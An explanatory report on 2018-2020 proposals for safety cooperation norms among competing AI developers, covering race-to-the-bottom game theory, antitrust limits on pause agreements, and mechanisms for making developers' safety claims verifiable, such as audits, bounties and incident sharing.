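# Proposals for cooperation norms among AI developers, 2018 to 2020, and what became of them

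## AI development in 2018 to 2020 and the proposals it prompted

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at AI companies, universities and non-profits published proposals for how competing AI developers could avoid cutting corners on safety. They suggested, among other things, that developers hold back risky models, let outsiders examine their systems, pay people who find faults in them, and keep a shared record of failures. Most of these measures were voluntary and had no legal force.

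The proposals concerned machine learning, in which a system learns a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. From about 2012 one branch of it, deep learning, began to rival people at recognising images and speech and at translating. *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage 2019) described the field that grew up around these successes. It is an insider's account, since Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, an AI laboratory, and wrote it as his doctoral dissertation. He found that talent, data, money and computing power were all very unevenly distributed. Google Brain and DeepMind, two research groups with the same parent company, routinely ran experiments on hundreds or thousands of computing cores, while groups elsewhere had fewer than a hundred. This concentration favoured cooperation in one way, because an understanding among a few laboratories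 would have covered most of the largest systems.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) found little regulation aimed at AI from governments, international standards or the industry itself, and little clarity about how existing laws would apply. There were limited exceptions. The European Union's data protection law already penalised companies that failed to protect privacy, and the Canadian government had built impact assessments into its rules on automated decisions.

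The field had many sets of ethics principles. A group around the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, drew up the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017, and hundreds of researchers contributed to a similar effort at the engineers' association IEEE. The United States and other governments signed principles at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Companies also wrote their own. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, cited a count of over 80 AI organisations with published principles, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The lists tended to converge on safety, security, fairness and privacy.

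Brundage and colleagues explained why this convergence settled less than it seemed to. Principles do not bind anyone, and it is often unclear what a principle such as fairness would require in a particular case, so two companies can endorse the same principle and mean different things by it. Outsiders usually could not see enough of a company's work to tell whether it kept to its principles, and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". Surveys showed that much of the public did not trust the companies to regulate themselves. Brundage and colleagues still saw some use in the documents, because a company that publishes a principle concedes that others may fairly judge it by that standard. Violations of a code of conduct are easier to show than violations of a code of ethics, because a code of conduct lists concrete behaviour.

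### What a cooperation norm is

A cooperation norm is a shared expectation that competing developers will each keep to some standard of responsible conduct, whether or not a law requires it. AI research already had a strong norm of openness. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) noted that machine learning researchers put a large share of their new work online, in anything from a rough outline to the full source code. They did so because others in the field expected it, although no law required it, and the proposals were made in the hope that caution could become a habit in the same way.

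Norms differ from laws, contracts and company policies. A law binds every company within a government's jurisdiction, including those that object to it, and courts and regulators enforce it. A contract binds only the parties that signed it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recounts that OpenAI had partners sign a non-commercial agreement when it let universities study then-unreleased versions of its language model GPT-2. That agreement put no duty on OpenAI's rivals. A company's own policy lasts only as long as the company wants it to. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable AI first. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI's chief executive published eight years later, contains no such promise, as Desmarais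 (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*.

A norm has no enforcer of this kind, and no single company can repeal it. Developers follow it because each believes that the others do and would think worse of one that did not. In practice the categories overlap. One company's policy can become a norm if rivals copy it and come to rely on it, and legislators can later write a norm into law.

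Askell and colleagues explain the need for such norms by describing safety as a collective action problem, in which all parties would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by not doing so. If one company saves time by testing less, the others have a reason to test less too, and the result is a race to the bottom. In the narrow sense used here, a company cooperates if it keeps its spending on responsible development at an acceptable level, and defects if it doesn't. Two companies that both test their translation software properly can still compete for customers on speed and price.

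### The proposals and the people behind them

Six texts and events make up the core of the period:

- February 2018: *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by 26 authors, on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI and what developers could do about it.
- April 2018: the OpenAI Charter, an unsigned company document. The date comes from press coverage at the time, in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018).
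- February to November 2019: OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, smallest version first, which 15 authors from OpenAI and elsewhere wrote up.
- July 2019: *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all at OpenAI.
- April 2020: *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by 59 authors, with ten recommendations for making developers' claims checkable.
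- November 2020: the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, which McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, introduced. It was a project of the Partnership on AI, a forum that technology companies fund and whose board they share with civil society groups.

The Malicious Use report came first and supplied many of the practices that later authors took up. It grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its authors came from 14 institutions, according to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018). The report covered only deliberate harm from technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years.

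*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argued that AI would reduce the labour that attacks require. A fraudster who writes a tailored message to each victim can deceive only so many people in a day. If software writes the messages, the same fraud costs less, more people can commit it, and they can aim it at more targets. The paper predicted that AI would expand existing threats in this way, make some new ones possible, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. Its examples covered digital security (automated hacking), physical security (swarms of small drones) and political security (mass surveillance and forged video).

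Brundage and colleagues made four main recommendations. Two were that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers and that a wider range of people should join the discussion. The other two applied directly to developers. One was that researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and warn those affected when they foresee a harmful application. The other was that the field should borrow good practices from disciplines with longer experience of technology that can be used for good or harm, above all computer security. They took two practices from computer security: red teaming, a structured effort to find flaws in a system from an attacker's point of view, and confidential channels for reporting a flaw before it becomes public.

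They also questioned the norm of openness, asking whether researchers should assess the risks of certain results before publishing them, whether a company could let customers use a system through a central service without handing over its technical details, and whether trusted organisations could share sensitive work among themselves. They said developers should make red teaming a priority, but mostly left their other ideas as questions. They warned that companies should not use fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy whose real motive was commercial. They also did not think that withholding code would be enough by itself, because some developers would not comply and determined attackers could steal it.

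The February 2018 report treated the "race to the bottom" between developers as real and urgent but beyond its scope. It therefore listed things a careful developer might do without explaining why a company would do them while its rivals did not. Askell and colleagues took up that question seventeen months later.

They had ties to the first group. Brundage co-wrote all four of the signed texts from February 2018 to April 2020. Ten of the 26 Malicious Use authors signed the April 2020 report, as did all three people who wrote the cooperation paper and six of the 15 who wrote up GPT-2. McGregor thanked Jingying Yang of the Partnership on AI, another of the 2020 authors, for sponsoring his work on the incident database. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit body, held a meeting on cooperation among AI developers in San Francisco in June 2019. Participants included a member of OpenAI's board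 and staff of DeepMind, the Partnership on AI and research centres at Oxford and Cambridge. The participant list in Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, includes six people who later co-wrote the 2020 report.

This matters for how much weight the texts carry together. Where they agree, that is largely one circle of people developing its own ideas, and it would be a mistake to count it as several independent findings. The circle also had an uneven footing in the industry. OpenAI employees had a hand in all of the signed texts up to April 2020, and a few Google researchers and one from Intel signed the last of them, but nobody on its list gave Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon or DeepMind as an affiliation. A norm among competitors needs the competitors, and most of them were not among the authors. (Two of the Malicious Use authors then at OpenAI, Dario Amodei and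 Jack Clark, went on to co-found a competitor themselves, Anthropic.)

### How to tell whether a proposal took hold

To test uptake fairly, this report uses a fixed set of leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta (formerly Facebook) and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. All five are American, so the report also looks at Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China to check whether a practice has spread beyond the United States. Anthropic and xAI were founded after the proposals appeared, which makes the test somewhat harder, because an established norm should also reach newcomers. The report grades uptake on a four-level scale.

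| Grade | What the leading developers do |
| --- | --- |
| Not taken up | They make no lasting use of the practice |
| Piloted | They have run a few limited trials |
| Common | Most of them follow the practice, but unevenly |
| Standard practice | All of them follow it routinely |

A hypothetical proposal might ask every developer to rehearse once a year how it would withdraw a dangerous model within an hour. If two of the five companies tried this once and published a blog post about it, the proposal's grade would be "piloted". If four held rehearsals, but some skipped years or left out their largest models, the grade would be "common". It would be "standard practice" only if all five rehearsed every year. If a legislature then made the rehearsal compulsory, the proposal would get a separate note, "required by law", but its grade would change only when the companies' conduct did, because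 companies can be slow to obey a law and can also adopt a practice long before one exists.

Even the top grade would leave open whether the rehearsals had any effect and whether the proposal caused them. All five companies might rehearse every year and still take a week to withdraw a model in a real emergency. They might also have started after an accident, or because insurers insisted, without anyone there having read the proposal. Adoption is easier to establish than effect or cause, since companies tend to publicise what they do. Judging effect requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise, and judging cause requires evidence of why people inside a company made a decision.

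The 2018 Malicious Use report "did not apparently influence publication norms or other behavior directly", its first author, Brundage, wrote in 2019, though he had some reason to claim credit for it. By his account, norms began to change faster only that year, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 and researchers had a concrete case to argue about. He was writing less than two years after the report, so it may have had a slower or less direct influence. But a developer's use of red team exercises today is, by itself, weak evidence that the report influenced it, since security teams in other industries had already used them for years.

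People who thought about these proposals disagreed about how much voluntary norms could achieve. Askell and colleagues were the more hopeful. They argued that developers are not bound to race, because their incentives depend partly on how far they trust one another and what they stand to lose, and both of those can change. The 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which shared some authors with their paper, emphasized evidence. A developer that is willing to be careful if its rivals are careful still has to know whether they are, and it can't learn that from a published promise. Sceptics doubted that norms would hold once caution put developers at a serious disadvantage, even with better evidence, and looked to law for anything that had to last. Both papers also saw a role for outside institutions. Askell and colleagues counted regulation and liability among the ordinary reasons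 why companies make safe products, and the 2020 report said that verification alone would be insufficient without governments and standards bodies to align developers' incentives with the public interest. The disagreement was over how much could be left to developers in the meantime.

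## The case that competing developers can cooperate on safety

Companies in most industries have commercial reasons to make safe products. Customers pay less for a product they think is dangerous, courts can make companies compensate people their products injure, and regulators can fine companies or keep their products off the market. Askell and colleagues argued in a 2019 paper that AI companies face the same pressures in a weaker form, and that competition can weaken them further. They still thought companies could avoid the resulting race to the bottom on safety.

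### Why the usual incentives may be too weak

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex machine learning system, much as airline passengers cannot judge the software that helps fly the aircraft. The developer may not know much more. Even the makers of neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind deep learning, struggle to explain how these models reach decisions, so a company can sincerely believe that a dangerous system is safe. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor plan if the first failure might be irreversible.

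According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that the market gives developers a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This is plausible when buyers can see the danger and would be harmed by it themselves.

However, much of the harm would fall on other people. When a court uses software to assess defendants before trial, a biased prediction hurts the defendant, not the court that bought the software. Other harms, such as a loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to attribute to one company. The largest harms could exceed everything a company and its insurers own, and a company has little financial reason to prevent damage it would never have to pay for.

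Regulators could make up for some of this, but they would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies can move to another country. Askell and colleagues added that badly designed rules can increase the risk to the public.

A race to the bottom begins when several companies are building a similar system and each would rather finish first than second, and second than third. If they all cut back on testing to finish sooner, they may end up in roughly the same order as they would have anyway, but with riskier products. In the worst case, they keep reducing testing until winning is barely worth it for the winner.

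A price war is also a collective action problem, but customers gain from it, whereas a race to the bottom on safety hurts the public as well as the companies. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers together had already raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept.

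The argument assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and Askell and colleagues said outright that this assumption may be false. The first company to market can patent its inventions, make it costly for users to switch, and buy up scarce hardware and talent. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that they often do better. If being first is worth little, companies have little reason to cut corners for speed. The paper is therefore an analysis of pessimistic scenarios and makes no forecast. (It does not need a finish line, since companies that are forever trying to stay ahead of one another feel the same pressure, at least until one of them has an entrenched lead.)

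### When cooperating pays

To find out what would make cooperation rational, Askell and colleagues used a simple game. Each of two companies either cooperates or defects. The first company's payoffs are:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company cooperates | a | b |
| Company defects | c | d |

Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimation, that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating then has an expected value of p·a + (1−p)·b, and defecting has an expected value of p·c + (1−p)·d. The company should cooperate if

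p·a + (1−p)·b > p·c + (1−p)·d.

The paper's five factors correspond to the five letters.

| Factor | Term | What makes cooperation more attractive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | p rises | The company thinks its rival more likely to cooperate |
| Shared upside | a rises | Mutual care brings the company more |
| Low exposure | b rises | Being careful alone costs it less |
| Low advantage | c falls | Cutting corners alone gains it less |
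| Shared downside | d falls | Mutual corner-cutting leaves it worse off |

A footnote in the paper reverses two of these. It lists a higher c and a lower b as reasons to cooperate, but the inequality and the paper's own definitions of low exposure and low advantage imply the opposite. The paper also mentions an exception to the first row. In games where each side does best by doing the opposite of the other, more trust makes cooperation less attractive.

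Suppose a company's payoff is a = 4 if it and its rival are both careful, b = 0 if only it is careful, c = 3 if only its rival is careful, and d = 2 if neither is. If the rival is careful with probability p, being careful is worth 4p and cutting corners is worth 3p + 2(1−p), or p + 2, so being careful is the better choice only if p exceeds 2/3. A company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful will therefore cut corners, even though it would prefer that both be careful. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

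If a fine or a loss of customers reduces c to 2, defecting is worth 2 whatever the rival does, and the threshold falls to 1/2. The same company will now cooperate, even though it trusts its rival no more than before.

If c is 5, the condition becomes 4p > 3p + 2, or p > 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even complete trust is not enough. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, and someone has to change the payoffs to resolve it.

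Repeating the game can change the companies' incentives. Suppose that they keep playing with c = 5, and that each cooperates until the other defects and then never again. A company that defects gets 5 instead of 4 in that round, but 2 instead of 4 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one in three. For this reason, Askell and colleagues thought that a single-round game makes the problem look harder than it is. But they conceded that very rapid progress in AI would make the real race more like a single round, because a company that got far ahead would have little to fear from retaliation.

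They acknowledged other simplifications. Real companies cooperate to varying degrees, may neglect safety without intending to, and often can't tell whether a rival is keeping its word. The last point is a difficulty for the whole approach because it leaves a company with little basis for estimating p.

### Four ways to improve the odds

Askell and colleagues proposed four strategies, which they described as coarse-grained and in need of further research.

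One recommendation was to promote accurate beliefs. Some companies might think safety risks are negligible, or overestimate how much their interests conflict with their rivals'. Correcting such a mistake takes few resources and changes the values a company uses in the inequality. A related recommendation was to avoid hostile talk about AI races, because a company that expects its rivals to defect is more likely to defect itself.

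The proposals also called for competitors to do joint research on problems whose solutions they could all use, such as test data for safety research or defences against the misuse of synthetic media. A shared solution reduces the work each company must do to be careful, and working together gives each some idea of what the others are doing. Such collaboration is difficult because research is hard to separate from product plans. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models in 2025, they tested only models already released to the public.

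Openness to oversight was the strategy most directly aimed at building trust. A company could explain why it released or withheld a system, let visitors into its laboratory, or open individual systems to detailed scrutiny. Askell and colleagues suggested that rivals open up gradually, with each step depending on the last, so that no rival has much to gain by backing out at any one point. They did not want full transparency, which could expose private data or help people misuse a system.

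The remaining strategy was to reward high standards and penalise low ones. Critics and admirers can affect a company's reputation, customers and philanthropists can direct money, and governments can impose penalties. A supplier might offer careful developers early access to the newest computing hardware. Askell and colleagues thought that well-designed incentives could help with all five factors at once.

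These strategies suit different situations. Better information helps a company that would cooperate if it trusted its rivals, as in the example where c is 3. If c is really 5, a company with accurate beliefs will still do better by defecting, so cooperation requires someone to supply a reward or a penalty. The paper contains no estimate of which case describes the AI industry.

### What race models and experiments found

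Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already built a mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it as a single-round game between any number of teams. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A higher safety level lowers the team's score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1−e to each loser, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

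If the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a margin m, the runner-up can overtake a leader at safety level s by choosing a level just below s − m. Winning that way is worth about s − m to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1−e)·s, where e is enmity. The runner-up will therefore hold back as long as s is no higher than m/e, and the leader will choose that level, or full safety if m is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

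The danger thus comes from close rivals that fear losing to each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger can grow as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. This complicates the advice to share more information, though a company could in principle reveal how carefully it tests without revealing how advanced its next system is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), however, describes a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace.

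In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han and colleagues modeled the race between AI developers as a series of rounds. A team that plays safe gives up some of its payoff in each round and advances at normal speed. An unsafe team keeps its full payoff and moves faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. The results depended heavily on the length of the race, and teams that ignored safety tended to come out ahead when the race could be won quickly.

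A later version, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), includes a chance that others find out about a team's unsafe conduct and refuse its products. The teams share each round's benefit in proportion to their speed. Suppose the benefit is 4, safety costs 1, and unsafe teams move three times as fast. Two safe teams each get 2, or 1 after the cost of safety. An unsafe team facing a safe one gets 3, or nothing if it is caught. Leaving aside the prize for finishing first, safety is the better choice against a safe rival only if the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. In the terms of the 2019 paper, exposure lowers c, so outside scrutiny can alter the payoffs as well as the level of trust.

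The models differ on whether the prospect of a catastrophe would make companies stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a low risk allows racing to go on indefinitely and a high risk rules it out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that players race however large the catastrophe is. Its reasoning is that the catastrophe hurts a player just as much if the rival causes it, so the loss cancels out when the player decides whether to race.

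The simple game suggests that a company's choice depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do. Subtracting 10 from every outcome in the first set of numbers where at least one company cuts corners lowers the trust needed for cooperation from 67% to about 15%, because a lone defector now brings disaster on itself. But a company that is certain its rival will defect still defects, since defecting yields −8 and cooperating yields −10. Fear of catastrophe therefore gives a company a strong reason to cooperate only if it thinks its rival might cooperate too.

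*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) offers some evidence on how people behave in such games. Participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had done before, and those who were behind had a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option. The first result fits the claim that cooperation depends on trust. The second suggests that a norm is most likely to fail with the companies that are trailing. However, laboratory players may behave differently from boards of directors, and an idealised game leaves out most of what a company stands to lose.

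Others doubt the matrix describes the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as humans across most tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that this race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, companies may need little reward or penalty to cooperate, and correcting their beliefs would do more than the example with c = 5 implies.

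### What competitors may lawfully agree

Companies that want to cooperate must still comply with antitrust law, which exists to stop rivals from colluding at their customers' expense. Brundage and colleagues devoted an appendix of their 2020 report to it. US courts treat a few kinds of agreement, including deals on prices, output and who serves which customers, as illegal "per se", regardless of the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Brundage and colleagues concluded that joint safety work could benefit consumers if companies followed proper antitrust procedures, and warned companies not to use it as cover for practices that hurt consumers.

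Agreements to slow down are the hardest to defend under antitrust law because they look like limits on output. Felstead examined a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides on its own to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. Rivals who contract with one another to pause risk being condemned under the per se rule. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. OpenAI's old Charter promise to assist a rival could have raised a similar problem once the two companies worked out terms.

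Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause will hold only with firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, but that a plaintiff could use each of these to prove that an agreement existed. The same measures follow from the 2019 analysis, since verification raises p and penalties lower c.

A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding to protect public safety. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main US antitrust statute. Felstead allowed that judges might treat catastrophic risks from AI more leniently, but a company's lawyers would have to advise it to take that chance, and it would face triple damages if the courts disagreed.

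Antitrust specialists disagree about how serious an obstacle the law is. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the US law firm Holland & Knight, stresses that wording matters, because a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. Even a shared standard can create legal problems. The European Commission fined carmakers the equivalent of about a billion dollars after they worked together on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required. A safety norm is easier to defend if it sets a minimum without also discouraging companies from exceeding it.

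In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering some safety discussions. Six days later, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging an illegal pact. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to slow down, not to any company doing so on its own. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), dated 8 November, described the complaint and mentioned no ruling.

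Officials were skeptical of the waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Smaller competitors were also suspicious. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. OpenAI said it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and did not need a waiver to do so.

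Several officials thought existing antitrust law already left developers enough room to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's head in late 2026, invited developers to bring him concrete concerns and alluded to a 2014 statement in which the two antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Sharing reports of AI failures and testing methods would fit that model fairly well, but agreeing on how fast to develop AI or when to release it would not.

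The agencies could make the boundary clearer, but they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a 2026 commentary, notes that they opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 but had issued none after comments closed in May. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts that November. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance. In Congress, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems and about cyber and biological threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. It would let companies warn each other but not agree on a pace. Felstead thought the cleanest solution was a statute requiring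 developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He saw no sign that one was coming.

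## The case that promises must be checkable

Askell and colleagues acknowledged that companies often can't tell whether a rival is keeping its word. In April 2020, Brundage and colleagues addressed this problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, asking what evidence developers could produce about their own conduct.

Published principles could not show a developer that its competitors were testing carefully, so it might suspect that it alone was paying for such testing and start to cut corners as well. Brundage and colleagues described other people who need evidence too, such as a user who wants to run sensitive documents through translation software, a regulator trying to trace the cause of a self-driving car accident, and an academic who wants to study large AI systems without a company's computing power. They compared this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer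 because of the laws, technology and institutions that support its safety claims, rather than because of its publicity.

### From a vague promise to a verifiable claim

A claim is verifiable if it is falsifiable and people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely it is to be true. This is a looser standard than formal verification, which requires a mathematical proof that a program has some property. Brundage and colleagues listed typical promises by developers, from "we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" to a promise to follow the data protocols that the company has specified. It is hard to imagine an observation that would refute the first promise, but an inspector with access to the company's records could quickly refute the second if it were false.

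The method for connecting evidence to claims came from safety engineering, where it is known as claims, arguments and evidence. The operator of a nuclear plant, for example, claims that the plant is safe, offers test results and design records as evidence, and argues why they support the claim. A regulator can then challenge any part of the case.

Suppose a company that sells translation software promises to keep its customers' data private. This could mean that its staff can't read customers' documents, that it doesn't sell them, or that the software will never repeat one customer's text to another. Differential privacy is one way to make the last meaning precise. It adds random noise so that an analysis reveals patterns in a group but little about any one member.

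Brundage and colleagues explained differential privacy with a survey. Each respondent secretly flips a coin, answers honestly if it lands heads, and otherwise flips again to choose the answer. People whose true answer is yes will say yes three times in four, and the others will say it one time in four, so a yes doesn't prove that someone's true answer is yes. But if 40% of a large sample say yes, the researcher can estimate that the true share is about 30%, because the expected share of yes answers is a quarter plus half the true share. The ratio between the two probabilities, here three, limits how much an answer can reveal. Specialists call its natural logarithm, about 1.1, the "privacy budget", and a smaller budget means stronger protection.

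The company could now claim that it trained its software on customers' documents with a privacy budget of at most 1.1 per customer. The evidence would be the training code, the logs of the training run, the calculation of the budget, and the results of attempts to extract customers' text from the finished system. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could inspect the code and logs, and academics with access to the system could attempt the extraction. Most customers could do neither and would have to rely on someone who could.

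The new claim is also narrower than the old one. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about whether a particular person's data went into the system. If the documents included medical letters, the software might still reveal which drug doctors usually prescribe for a certain illness, and so reveal something about everyone who takes that drug.

### The workshop and the authors

The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco for 35 people from universities, AI companies and civil society. Partnership on AI's *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development* credits Jingying Yang, a staff member there, with helping to host the workshop and bring in more participants for the report. Only 14 of the 35 workshop attendees are among the report's 59 authors.

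The lead authors first planned to cover trust in AI development as a whole, but narrowed the subject to verifiable claims, partly because outside reviewers persuaded them that they were straying beyond their expertise. They also acknowledged that fewer than a third of the workshop's participants were women, and that it lacked people of colour, people with disabilities and people from low-income communities, groups that include some of the people most exposed to harm from AI.

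Specialists drafted the parts on their own fields. According to a note on the title page, being listed as an author does not imply endorsing every part, except for the five lead authors. A Google researcher's name on the list is therefore weak evidence that the researcher supported outside audits, for example, and even weaker evidence that Google did. External reviewers commented on portions of the text, but nobody formally peer-reviewed the whole. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version by 12 of the authors, was peer-reviewed and published in *Science*. It updated seven of the ten proposals and left out the three on computer hardware.

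### The ten recommendations

Brundage and colleagues defined a "mechanism" as any process, system or approach that produces evidence about a developer's behaviour. For each of the ten mechanisms they chose, they identified a problem and made a recommendation.

| Mechanism | Problem | Who should act | Request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third-party audits | Outsiders see too little of a developer's work to check its claims | A coalition of developers, civil society groups, policymakers and others | Create a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits |
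| Red teaming | Developers miss risks that an attacker might exploit | Developers | Run exercises, and share good practices and tools |
| Bias and safety bounties | Outsiders have little incentive, and no formal process, to look for faults and report them | Developers | Pilot bounties |
| Incident sharing | A developer that reveals its failures alone pays a price for it | Developers | Share more information, including through joint channels |
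| Audit trails | AI systems lack traceable logs of how people designed, built and ran them | Standards bodies, with academia and industry | Develop requirements for safety-critical uses |
| Interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its outputs) | It is hard to check claims about a system whose workings nobody can see | Developers and funding bodies | Support research, with a focus on risk assessment and audits |
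| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Standards for comparing new techniques are lacking, and so are the skills to use them | Developers | Develop, share and use tools, and measure them against common standards |
| Secure hardware | The best protection against theft of data and models exists on ordinary chips but not on specialised AI chips | Industry and academia | Develop security features for AI chips, or agree on best practices |
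| Precise measurement of computing power | Without a standard measure, developers' figures are hard to compare or check | One or more AI laboratories | Estimate the computing power behind a single project in great detail, and report whether others could do the same |
| Computing power for academics | Academics can't afford to test claims about the largest systems | Government funding bodies | Substantially increase funding |

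Many of these requests were modest. Brundage and colleagues asked for a task force to study audits rather than asking any company to submit to one, because nobody had established how to audit an AI system, who should pay, or how to protect trade secrets. They asked only for pilot bounty programmes because developers would have to decide how much to pay for a report of bias and how to avoid rewarding the wrong kind of work. A single project at one laboratory could have met the request about measuring computing power, and Brundage and colleagues said they did not favour making such detailed accounts compulsory.

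A fair judgment of uptake has to consider what Brundage and colleagues asked for. If two developers each ran a bounty for a few months, the practice would be graded only "piloted" on the four-level scale, but those developers would have done everything asked of them. A developer that hired an outside auditor would have done more than was asked. Red teaming is more straightforward because developers were asked to do it and share what they learned. Several other requests were addressed to standards bodies and governments, so developers' conduct can show only part of what became of those requests.

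Some mechanisms depend on others. An auditor needs an audit trail, and reliable figures on computing power would make some kinds of concealment harder. If a company owned far more computing power than it reported using on the audited project, the auditor could ask what the rest was used for. Incident sharing needs an intermediary, because a company that reports a failure embarrasses itself so that others can learn from it. Brundage and colleagues suggested that a neutral body collect reports under non-disclosure agreements and remove the companies' names.

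OpenAI said it was looking to adopt several of the mechanisms in the future. It did not specify which ones or when, so the statement was hardly a verifiable claim by the report's definition.

### How evidence would change the companies' choices

In the cooperation game's first example, a company should be careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too, so evidence about the rival's behavior could change what the company should do.

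Suppose a company is 60% sure that its rival is careful. If careless companies publish the same promises as careful ones, reading the rival's promise should not change that figure. Now suppose an auditor examines the rival, and 95% of careful companies pass the audit but only 20% of careless ones do. Out of 100 such rivals, 57 would be careful and pass, and 8 would be careless and pass. A pass therefore raises the company's confidence to 57 out of 65, or about 88%, and being careful becomes the better choice.

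A lax audit would achieve much less. If 80% of careless companies passed, a pass would raise the company's confidence to only 64%, which is still too low. The strict audit could also destroy trust, since a failure would lower the company's confidence to about 9%.

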